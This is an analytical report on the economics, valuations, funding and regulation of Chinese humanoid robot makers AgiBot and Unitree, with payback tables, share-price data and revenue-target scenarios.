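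AgiBot's own plans suggest a similar scale. In June, it expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year for chip production, car parts, warehouses and commercial services, Zhang reported. That is about a tenth of the number it shipped in the first half. Wang said Unitree had held back from large-scale deployment because its robots were not yet efficient or versatile enough to compete with people, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). Unitree uses some of its robots for simple testing in its own factories.

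### A payback calculation

A factory that buys a robot saves the wages of the people it replaces but has to pay for the robot, its repairs and someone to look after it. The example below uses these assumptions:

- **Price:** 300,000 yuan. Morgan Stanley put the average humanoid at $46,000 in 2025, or about 310,000 yuan, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. Individual models vary widely, from 180,000 yuan for EngineAI's basic full-size robot to about 670,000 for one from Matrix Robotics.
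- **Working life:** five years.
- **Hours:** 3,300 a year, from 300 days of 11 hours, as in the Longcheer broadcast.
- **Speed:** the same as a person, as AgiBot claims.
- **Labour cost:** 30 yuan an hour. Companies that hire people to record movement data offer about 20 yuan, and a factory also pays for insurance and often for meals and housing.
- **Supervision:** one person for every three robots, at the same hourly cost.
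- **Maintenance:** 10% of the price each year.

The robot does work that would cost 99,000 yuan a year in wages. Its share of the supervisor's cost is 33,000 yuan and maintenance is 30,000, which leaves a saving of 36,000 yuan a year. At that rate the factory would recover the robot's price in 8.3 years, more than three years after the robot had worn out.

| Change to the example | Saving per year (yuan) | Time to recover the price |
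|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 8.3 years |
| Three-quarters of human speed | 11,250 | 26.7 years |
| Half of human speed | −13,500 | never |
| One supervisor per robot | −30,000 | never |
| One supervisor per 10 robots | 59,100 | 5.1 years |
| Labour costs 40 yuan an hour | 58,000 | 5.2 years |
| Maintenance at half the cost | 51,000 | 5.9 years |
| Price of 150,000 yuan | 51,000 | 2.9 years |
| Two shifts a day | 102,000 | 2.9 years |
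| Two shifts, one supervisor per 10 robots | 148,200 | 2.0 years |

A robot that is 10% slower takes 11.5 years to pay for itself instead of 8.3, a bigger effect than a 10% change in any other input. The slower robot does less work but needs just as much supervision and maintenance.

Speed and supervision together decide whether a robot can ever pay. For each hour it works, the factory saves:

hourly labour cost × (speed compared with a person − supervisors per robot)

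Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. However, with one supervisor for every three robots, a robot working at a third of human speed saves nothing even before maintenance, whatever its price or working hours. In this example, a half-speed robot working 20 hours a day would only break even on its running costs at that ratio. With one supervisor for every ten robots, it would recover its price in about seven years.

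Once a robot is fast and independent enough, adding a second shift shortens the payback period as much as halving the price, because either one halves the machine's cost per hour worked. Morgan Stanley expects the average price to fall to about $21,000 by 2050, a little less than half its 2025 level. A factory that already runs at night could get nearly the same benefit now by using the robot on both shifts.

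Two reports of the same AgiBot event differ on how many robots one person can look after. According to Yicai's *给机器人算“绩效”* (2026), Wang Chuang, a senior vice-president, told reporters that one person had at first looked after one robot and later three, and that the company aimed to reach ten by the end of 2026. Leiphone reported that AgiBot had already reached ten and was aiming for 30. Yicai's lower figure is safer for this calculation. Peng also raised the cost of supervision, saying that customers would never buy at scale if each robot came with a "nanny".

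The example leaves out the engineers who install the robot and fix its early faults. If their work cost 100,000 yuan per robot, payback would take nearly three years longer. The example also compares the robot only with a person, though many factories could buy an ordinary robot arm instead. Rivière and Denain conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for an industrial job. AgiBot replies that the G2 needs no custom tooling and can handle several tablet models on one line, which is an advantage if products change often and retraining the robot costs little.

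### Worken

AgiBot's Worken measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and relative output. Robots that are broken, offline or under maintenance don't count as active. A relative output of 1.0 means a robot produces as much acceptable work per hour as a standard worker, so one Worken is about one hour of a competent person's work. The measure covers speed and hours, two of the inputs that matter most in the payback example.

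At the October launch, AgiBot showed scores for several sites. The highest was 33,480 Worken, from 300 robots performing at the Chimelong theme park, or about 112 per robot. If the score covers a month, as the live display at the event apparently did, each robot did the equivalent of a little under four hours of human work a day.

The Chimelong score also shows the main difficulty with the measure. A robot on a tablet line can be compared with a person, who loads a known number of tablets per hour, but there is no such standard for a robot that dances or performs a trapeze act. AgiBot chooses what counts as a worker's output in those cases, calculates the scores itself and has applied to register Worken as a trademark. It could raise its total by setting a generous ratio for performances, where it has the most robots, and outsiders couldn't tell.

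Worken also leaves out supervision. A robot that works at human speed but needs its own attendant gets a full score, even though it saves the customer no labour. Subtracting the attendants' hours would fix this. For example, 300 robots that each did 112 hours of work would score 33,600. If 100 attendants each spent 112 hours with them, the net figure would be 22,400.

Worken appears in an industry report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology helped to compile. Leiphone treats this as official backing, but it does not mean that anyone has audited the scores. Billing by the Worken would be a stronger test, because a hotel paying that way would have good reason to check the hours and dispute the ratio. Wang Chuang suggested that customers might one day buy packages of work priced in Worken, though he said the idea was at an early stage.

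### Will general-purpose AI models overtake the robot makers?

By late 2026, people in the industry were asking whether general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra would make the robot companies' own AI unnecessary. Robocurve, a start-up that Y Combinator says builds real-world tests of AI models on robots, found some evidence for both answers when it had two models control a real robot arm. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 8 times, according to 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell to 10% when the task was to fit a puzzle piece into its slot.

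General models do much worse when they have to control a whole body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, tested earlier models on several robots, most of them simulated. None got a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor, and the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when moving a simulated arm directly. The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, but the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The strongest supervisors helped on tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do by itself.

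Part of the problem is speed. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second, but the general models made one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models made each decision, so the poor balancing results were still better than they would have been on a real robot.

AgiBot bases much of its defence on this delay. Yao said that general models are too slow and too expensive to run for factory work that needs quick, precise movements. AgiBot nevertheless told Caixin that the spread of general models into robotics was a major trend. It is training its own model, GO-3, and Yao said a preview version ranked first in three tests that others had recently used to assess GPT-6. AgiBot also reported that training on a group of 100 robots, with extra practice on failed attempts, had raised the success rate from around 50% to 98%.

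Peng argued that robot makers would benefit whichever way the technology developed. If general models became powerful and widely available, companies would compete to connect them to the physical world cheaply and reliably. If models still needed data from particular robots and workplaces, the companies with the most robots at work would have the most data.

Both parts of Peng's argument have gaps. If every maker can use the same powerful model, customers may choose the cheapest body, and prices are already falling. Owning many robots helps with data only if those robots do useful work, and data from a machine that dances or waves at shoppers does little to train a model to assemble parts. The best models could also stay private, with their owners charging robot makers to use them, a third possibility that Peng's argument leaves out. Google already promotes Gemini Robotics 2 as one brain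 for any robot, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Unitree is also building its own models. It reported that the reasoning module of one, WLA-1.0, scored 82.0 on a test of where to place objects, against 69.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The scores in its comparison come from different companies' reports and test set-ups, and they measure how well a model understands a picture, not whether a robot can complete the task.

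Wang described another use for general-purpose models at Unitree. Advanced AI would read research papers, write control code, test it in simulation and load it onto a robot, and engineers and other AI systems would judge the results. The model would do engineering work instead of controlling the robot in real time, so it wouldn't matter if it took minutes to respond. The Anthropic study gives the idea some support, since several models that struggled to balance a simulated four-legged robot directly could write a program that kept it upright for nearly two seconds.

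General models will probably take over planning first, such as working out what a spoken request means or which object to move next. They are less of a threat to the robot makers in fast limb control, but AgiBot's argument about delay applies only to large, slow models. A company such as Google can train a small, fast model for robots, and it has far more money and computing power than AgiBot or Unitree.

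## What growth do investors expect, and why have new listings slowed?

Unitree's share price makes sense only if its revenue nearly doubles every year until 2030. AgiBot needs much less to justify its valuation. Meeting its own revenue target of 10 billion yuan in 2027 and earning a healthy profit on it would be roughly enough. New listings of humanoid robot makers have slowed. Press reports attribute this to informal instructions from China's securities regulator, which has not confirmed them. Bankers also point to weak markets and stricter checks on all loss-making companies.

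### Unitree's share price

Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan by selling new shares at 150.80 yuan each. Only 0.0181% of applications succeeded, or about one in 5,500, according to 潮涌AI. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the issue price, then lost nearly two-thirds of their value in eight weeks. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) puts the low at 404.03 yuan on 15 October. By 10 November the price had doubled from that low, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026).

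| Date in 2026 | Price (yuan) | Company's value (billion yuan) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | 150.80 | 61 | issue price |
| 19 August | 1,100 | 445 | opening price and highest so far |
| 19 August | 845 | 342 | first close |
| 14 September | 470 | 190 | close |
| 15 October | 404.03 | 163 | lowest so far |
| 26 October | 672 | 272 | close, before a risk warning |
| 28 October | 695.90 | 281.5 | close, before third-quarter results |
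| 23 November | 651.89 | 264 | during trading |
| 30 November | 818.25 | 331 | during trading |
| 1 December | 747.12 | 302 | midday |

The November and December prices come from 卢 (2026), in *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*, 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026) and 林 (2026), in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*.

In response to the October rise in its share price, Unitree told investors on 26 October that it had no undisclosed news and that its directors and controlling shareholder had not traded during the rise, according to 张 (2026), in *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元*. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Unitree had issued a similar notice six days earlier, when the price was 526.03 yuan.

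One reason for such large swings is that few of the shares can be traded. On 26 October, trades worth 7.465 billion yuan amounted to 37.72% of the tradable shares, so all the tradable shares were worth about 20 billion yuan, or roughly 7% of the company. A fairly small group of buyers can therefore move the price used to value the whole company. Many more shares could come onto the market when the restrictions on selling the other 93% end.

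### A price-to-earnings ratio of 465

In a notice, Unitree put its price-to-earnings ratio (market value divided by annual profit) at 465.22 on 26 October, compared with an average of 38.54 for Chinese makers of general equipment. It also warned of a "valuation correction" if humanoids reach large-scale commercial use more slowly than expected.

At the issue price, the price-to-earnings ratio was 219.23, so it roughly doubled while the share price rose about four and a half times. The two ratios use different profits. The ratio at the issue price fits Unitree's 2025 net profit of 278 million yuan, which a one-off share payment had reduced. The later ratio fits the 584 million yuan that Unitree earned in the 12 months to June 2026, which no longer included that payment. With that profit, the ratio at the issue price would have been about 104.

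Third-quarter profit was lower than a year earlier, which reduced the 12-month total to about 560 million yuan. At the closing price on 28 October, the price-to-earnings ratio was about 500. Investors seem to have paid little attention, since the shares were down only 4.3% by midday after the results.

### Reports of window guidance

Officials warned about the robot boom before the slowdown in listings became news. On 28 August, nine days after Unitree's flotation, they urged the industry not to follow the trend blindly and stressed real uses and real demand, according to the technology outlet AI前线. More than 40 robotics companies were preparing or seeking listings at the time.

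On 9 September, The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* reported that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) had made it harder for humanoid makers to list. The CSRC had reportedly given some investment banks and investment firms informal, unpublished instructions, known as window guidance.

Accounts of the listing conditions differ slightly. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026), wrote that a company must show recurring revenue and also be on track to narrow its losses or achieve real innovation. AI前线 wrote that meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. Under Reuters' stricter version, a company with impressive technology but only one-off orders would not qualify.

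*China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), published in The Straits Times, cites Reuters' own sources. One said that humanoid listings were effectively frozen for now, while another described a slowdown with no formal ban. A third, close to investors, said regulators were asking whether revenue from projects backed by local governments could last. This source estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without revenue linked to data-collection centres. The article does not name the source of the estimate or the companies concerned.

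The CSRC did not respond to Reuters, so the guidance remains unconfirmed. Regulators probably sent some kind of signal, since two news organisations had separate sources, but Chinese bankers described it differently. A leading broker told the financial news agency Cailian Press that its bankers had not received window guidance. It said banks had been told to check advanced technology companies in general more carefully before sponsoring them. A banking executive told Yicai that the standard had not changed, and another banker said regulators were stricter with every company that had yet to make a profit.

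### The companies waiting to list

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's listing application on 20 March, after a preliminary review, and the shares began trading five months later, on 19 August. The companies seeking to list after Unitree have moved more slowly, Yicai reported in mid-September.

| Company | Stage of its application in mainland China | Profit or loss in 2025 (million yuan) | Trend |
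|---|---|---|---|
| DEEP Robotics | no progress since the exchange's questions in May | +28.7 | gross margin fell in early 2026 |
| Leju | no progress since the exchange's questions in May | −69.8 | loss grew in 2024 and 2025 |
| Dobot | passed review on 22 July, not yet sent for registration | −83.5 | expected a much larger loss in early 2026 |

Leju and Dobot would struggle to show narrowing losses. DEEP Robotics made a profit in 2025 and still had to wait, so losses alone do not explain the delay.

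Two press articles almost certainly reported Dobot's losses as AgiBot's, because the figures they gave for AgiBot for 2023, 2024 and 2025 exactly match Dobot's. AgiBot's actual losses are therefore unknown, and outsiders cannot check whether they are narrowing.

Conditions in the wider stock market may explain some of the slowdown. In July, before Unitree listed, the Shanghai market fell by 6.4% and Shenzhen's ChiNext board by 23%. The chipmaker CXMT raised about 57.9 billion yuan that month in the STAR Market's largest flotation. Bankers told Cailian Press that regulators had reason to limit new share sales in such a market, because each sale draws on the same investors' money. DEEP Robotics and Leju had been waiting since May, which also suggests the delays began before Unitree's shares fell.

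Companies are still trying to list. STAR Market Daily wrote in October that Noetix had reportedly filed confidentially in Hong Kong and could list in 2027, though Noetix had not responded to the report. Another start-up, 深朴智能, plans to invest about 810 million yuan in a struggling listed company and become its controlling shareholder. Zhang Zhikuan of Cornerstone Capital (基石资本), an AgiBot investor, told the newspaper that a purely financial deal of that kind was not necessarily good and that companies should concentrate on research and products.

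### Less money from venture funds

Venture investors make most of their money when they sell their shares, which in China usually happens after a company goes public, so they have less reason to invest when listings slow. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the investment database IT Juzi. That is about twice the total that companies disclosed, so IT Juzi has probably estimated the size of many rounds. Yicai counted 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, about 29% less than the average for the two previous quarters.

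Monthly counts vary widely. The second set in the table combines figures from 黎 (2026), in *6折具身老股，没人接*, and from 豹变's *具身智能还在等突破，VC已经换赛道了* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Yicai (billion yuan) | 黎 and 豹变 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| June | | 30.9 |
| July | 8.7 | |
| August | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| September | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| October | | 10.1 |

Funding fell by about 60% or more from August to September in both sets of data. August was unusually high because one $900 million round for XPeng's robotics company made up about a third of Yicai's total. Companies also announce rounds some time after agreeing to them, so investors committed part of the August money before Unitree's listing.

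Deal sizes have fallen more than the number of deals. Companies announced at least 70 deals between the start of October and 17 November, but only two were worth 1 billion yuan, according to *机器人融资调整，部分VC“收手”了* (胡, 2026). Rounds of that size were common among the leading start-ups in the first half of the year. The venture firm HongShan took part in at least 20 deals in the first half, eight in the third quarter and none from October to mid-November. Hillhouse took part in at least 18, four and one over the same periods.

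Prices for existing shares have dropped too. Before August, early investors in leading robot companies could sell their shares within minutes at 90% of the latest valuation, 黎 writes. By October, most offers were at 65% to 80%, and some were at half. One investor offered shares below 60% for two months without getting a firm bid. That price would still have been four times what the investor had paid, so the people most exposed to losses are those who bought in early 2026.

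Investors can get such discounts without the official valuation falling. One Shenzhen start-up planned to raise money at a valuation of 8 billion yuan. It sold new shares together with cheaper existing ones, which lowered the effective valuation to about 6 billion yuan, but it could still tell the public that its valuation had not fallen.

黎 also compares the 93.5 billion yuan that start-ups raised with the 1.72 billion yuan of tenders they won in the same six months, a ratio of 54 to one. This overstates the gap between funding and sales, because tenders leave out most private sales. AgiBot alone reported more revenue than the tender total. But fundraising was still clearly far ahead of orders. Wang Huadong of the venture firm Matrix Partners China, which led a 2021 funding round for Unitree, said that a cluster of listings by leading companies would probably mark the top of the cycle.

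### AgiBot's Hong Kong plans and new investors

AgiBot confirmed on 24 July that it had begun preparing to list in Hong Kong. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that investors at the time hoped for a listing as early as August, at a valuation of HK$40 to 50 billion. By October, an industry source had told QbitAI that AgiBot had given up on listing in 2026. AgiBot has not announced when it will file or which banks will sponsor it. Cailian Press named AgiBot among the companies that had already filed. This is possible because Hong Kong accepts confidential applications, but no other account confirms it.

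On 1 December, AgiBot announced that it had raised several billion yuan at a valuation of more than 60 billion yuan. In October, it had been seeking only 1 to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion, according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026).

The investors fall into three groups, based on Yicai's list:

- **State money:** the national AI industry fund, along with provincial and city investors such as Shandong Development.
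- **Financial firms:** the broker Guotai Haitong and several investment companies.
- **Industrial companies:** the Thai conglomerate CP Group, Fosun, the medical equipment maker Yuwell and the car dealer Yongda, among others.

These investors depend less on a quick listing than venture funds do. An investor told Yicai that financial backers were struggling to sell their stakes, while industrial companies cared more about working with the robot makers. A state fund may want to build up a national industry. Such investments show confidence in AgiBot, but they are weaker evidence that the shares are worth 60 billion yuan to someone who only wants a return.

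The round could also delay the listing. Under Hong Kong's rules, a company that completes a funding round after filing must wait 120 days before its shares can trade, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Completes New Funding Round Worth Billions of Yuan* (2026). If the round closed on 1 December, trading could not begin until the end of March 2027 unless the exchange granted a waiver. The rule may make little difference, because even Unitree's quick application took more than 120 days.

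The new valuation of more than 60 billion yuan may be a bigger obstacle, because AgiBot will have to list below its last private price unless stock market investors will pay as much. A flotation at the HK$50 billion (about 43 billion yuan) that investors hoped for in July would leave the newest shareholders with a loss of more than a quarter. Huang Lichong, a former sponsor of Hong Kong listings, told QbitAI that a private valuation of 50 billion yuan does not mean that stock market investors will pay the same.

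If AgiBot's new funding is as large as the company says, it can wait to go public. Its subsidiaries are also raising their own funds. The leasing company Qingtianzu announced a funding round worth hundreds of millions of yuan on 13 November, and investors valued the robotic hand maker Lingjie Dian at more than $1 billion in June.

### New export controls

On 30 November, China announced export controls on some legged robots and related technology from 29 December. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9% the next morning, and 林 reports that some analysts linked the fall to the announcement. Xinhua quoted the commerce ministry as saying that the items had military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the ministry would approve applications that met the rules.

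According to the official notice, exporters will need a licence for a walking robot that meets any one of several thresholds, including a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, a range of at least 15 kilometres and the ability to climb over obstacles at least 30 centimetres high. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined together to make a controlled machine, so the hardware rule mainly concerns four-legged robots. If Unitree sold the same share of its four-legged robots abroad in 2025 as of its products overall, those sales made up about 18% of its revenue. Only the models that meet a threshold would need a licence.

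The rules for software and technology are broader. They cover operating systems, simulation software, systems for training AI models, robotic-hand technology and other items specially designed for legged robots of any type, including humanoids. A maker could therefore export a two-legged robot freely but need a licence to supply some of its software, which matters for companies that hope to earn more from services abroad.

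### AgiBot and Unitree compared

AgiBot's latest valuation is about 15 times its annualized revenue, while Unitree's market value at the end of October was about 116 times its own. Both revenue figures extend the rate reported so far to a full year.

| | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Value | over 60 billion yuan | 281.5 billion yuan |
| Origin of the value | private funding round, 1 December | share price, 28 October |
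| Revenue reported | close to 2 billion yuan in six months | 1.817 billion yuan in nine months |
| Revenue at that rate for a year | about 4 billion yuan | about 2.42 billion yuan |
| Value divided by annual revenue | about 15 | about 116 |

No single correction would close the gap between the two companies' ratios. If AgiBot's total includes Swancor's resin sales, the rest of its business brings in about 2.4 billion yuan a year, almost the same as Unitree, and AgiBot's ratio rises to 25. Unitree's ratio was about 125 on 1 December, after its shares had risen further.

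Unitree should have a higher ratio than AgiBot because it makes a profit and publishes its accounts, but a ratio nearly eight times as high is hard to justify. Part of the difference comes from how investors set the two prices. Stock market investors who want to own a leading Chinese humanoid maker have had few choices besides Unitree, and only about 7% of its shares can trade. AgiBot's investors negotiated privately for shares they can't easily sell, which should lower the price.

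Private investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders don't, such as the right to sell their shares back if the company fails to list. These protections can raise a private valuation. Unitree's investors had such rights until September 2025, when an agreement ended them permanently. The terms AgiBot's investors received are not public.

Unitree's revenue would have to grow about 94% a year for four years, compared with 56% so far in 2026, for someone who bought the shares in October to break even. This assumes that by 2030 investors value Unitree like an average maker of general equipment, at 38.54 times profit. The company would then need an annual profit of 7.3 billion yuan to keep its October value of 281.5 billion. If it kept 21% of its revenue as net profit, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would need revenue of about 34 billion yuan, 14 times the present rate.

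Investors might still pay more than the average ratio in 2030 if Unitree were growing quickly, which would lower the revenue it needs. But its profit margin has been falling.

The same method gives a much more favorable result for AgiBot. At 38.54 times profit, a value of 60 billion yuan requires an annual profit of about 1.6 billion yuan. AgiBot would earn that in 2027 if it met its revenue target of 10 billion yuan and kept 16% as profit.

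### Can AgiBot reach 10 billion yuan in 2027?

Deng Taihua announced AgiBot's 2027 revenue target of 10 billion yuan at the April partner conference. If revenue for 2026 comes to about 4 billion yuan, it would have to reach two and a half times that in 2027. At the current revenue of 206,000 yuan per robot, AgiBot would have to sell about 48,500 robots to meet the target, or about 61,000 if revenue per robot fell by a fifth. It was building about 20,000 a year in 2026 but has the factory capacity for either number.

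Demand is less certain. Gasgoo reported that IDC expects humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 a year by 2030. If the world total is about 55,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow by 92% a year to reach that level, to roughly 106,000 in 2027. With a 35% share that year, AgiBot would sell 37,000 robots and take in 7.6 billion yuan. With a 43% share, Counterpoint's higher estimate, its revenue would be about 9.4 billion yuan.

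The target is therefore ambitious but possible, provided that the market nearly doubles and revenue per robot holds up. Cai Bingzhen of the Gaogong Robot Industry Research Institute told Hu that the robots would also have to become more reliable and handle more kinds of work, and that suppliers might struggle to keep up with production. Revenue seems to have been flat in the second quarter of 2026, so it was not on course to meet the target.

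### What 100 billion yuan in 2030 would take

AgiBot's reported revenue target for 2030 is 100 billion yuan, ten times its target for 2027. The 2030 target is less well documented than the 2027 one, and Hu's account of Deng's speech does not include it.

A 35% share of the 750,000 robots IDC forecasts worldwide is 262,500. To earn 100 billion yuan from them, AgiBot would need about 381,000 yuan per robot, nearly double today's figure, while makers are cutting prices. At today's revenue per robot, it would have to sell about 485,000 robots, or 65% of the forecast. If revenue per robot halved, it would have to sell about 970,000, more than the entire forecast.

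The alternative is income from services such as maintenance, software, data and paid work. The table shows how much of this income AgiBot would need if the market grows at a steady rate until 2030, AgiBot keeps its 35% share and no robot wears out. Under these assumptions, an average of about 395,000 AgiBot robots would be in use during 2030.

| Revenue per robot sold | Robot sales (billion yuan) | Services needed (billion yuan) | Services per robot in use, per year (yuan) |
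|---|---|---|---|
| 381,000 yuan | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 206,000 yuan, as in 2026 | 54 | 46 | about 116,000 |
| 103,000 yuan, half as much | 27 | 73 | about 185,000 |

In the earlier factory example, a robot that works one shift a day at human speed replaces 99,000 yuan of wages a year, so no factory would pay 116,000 yuan a year in service fees for it. With two shifts and one supervisor for every ten robots, the factory would save about 178,000 yuan a year per robot before maintenance. If the 116,000 yuan fee included maintenance, the factory would keep 62,000 yuan a year, enough to recover the robot's price of 206,000 yuan in a little over three years. But the average AgiBot robot would have to do that much work, counting those that now dance or greet visitors. If the robot price were halved, the required fee would be 185,000 yuan, more than the factory saves.

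Renting out robots and selling data would not easily close the gap either, because AgiBot can't count a rented robot as a sale, and data prices are falling.

Europe is a more promising market for services than China because customers in countries with higher wages could afford larger fees. China's new controls may require AgiBot to get a licence to supply some of the software behind those services for legged robots, though its wheeled models appear to fall outside the rules.
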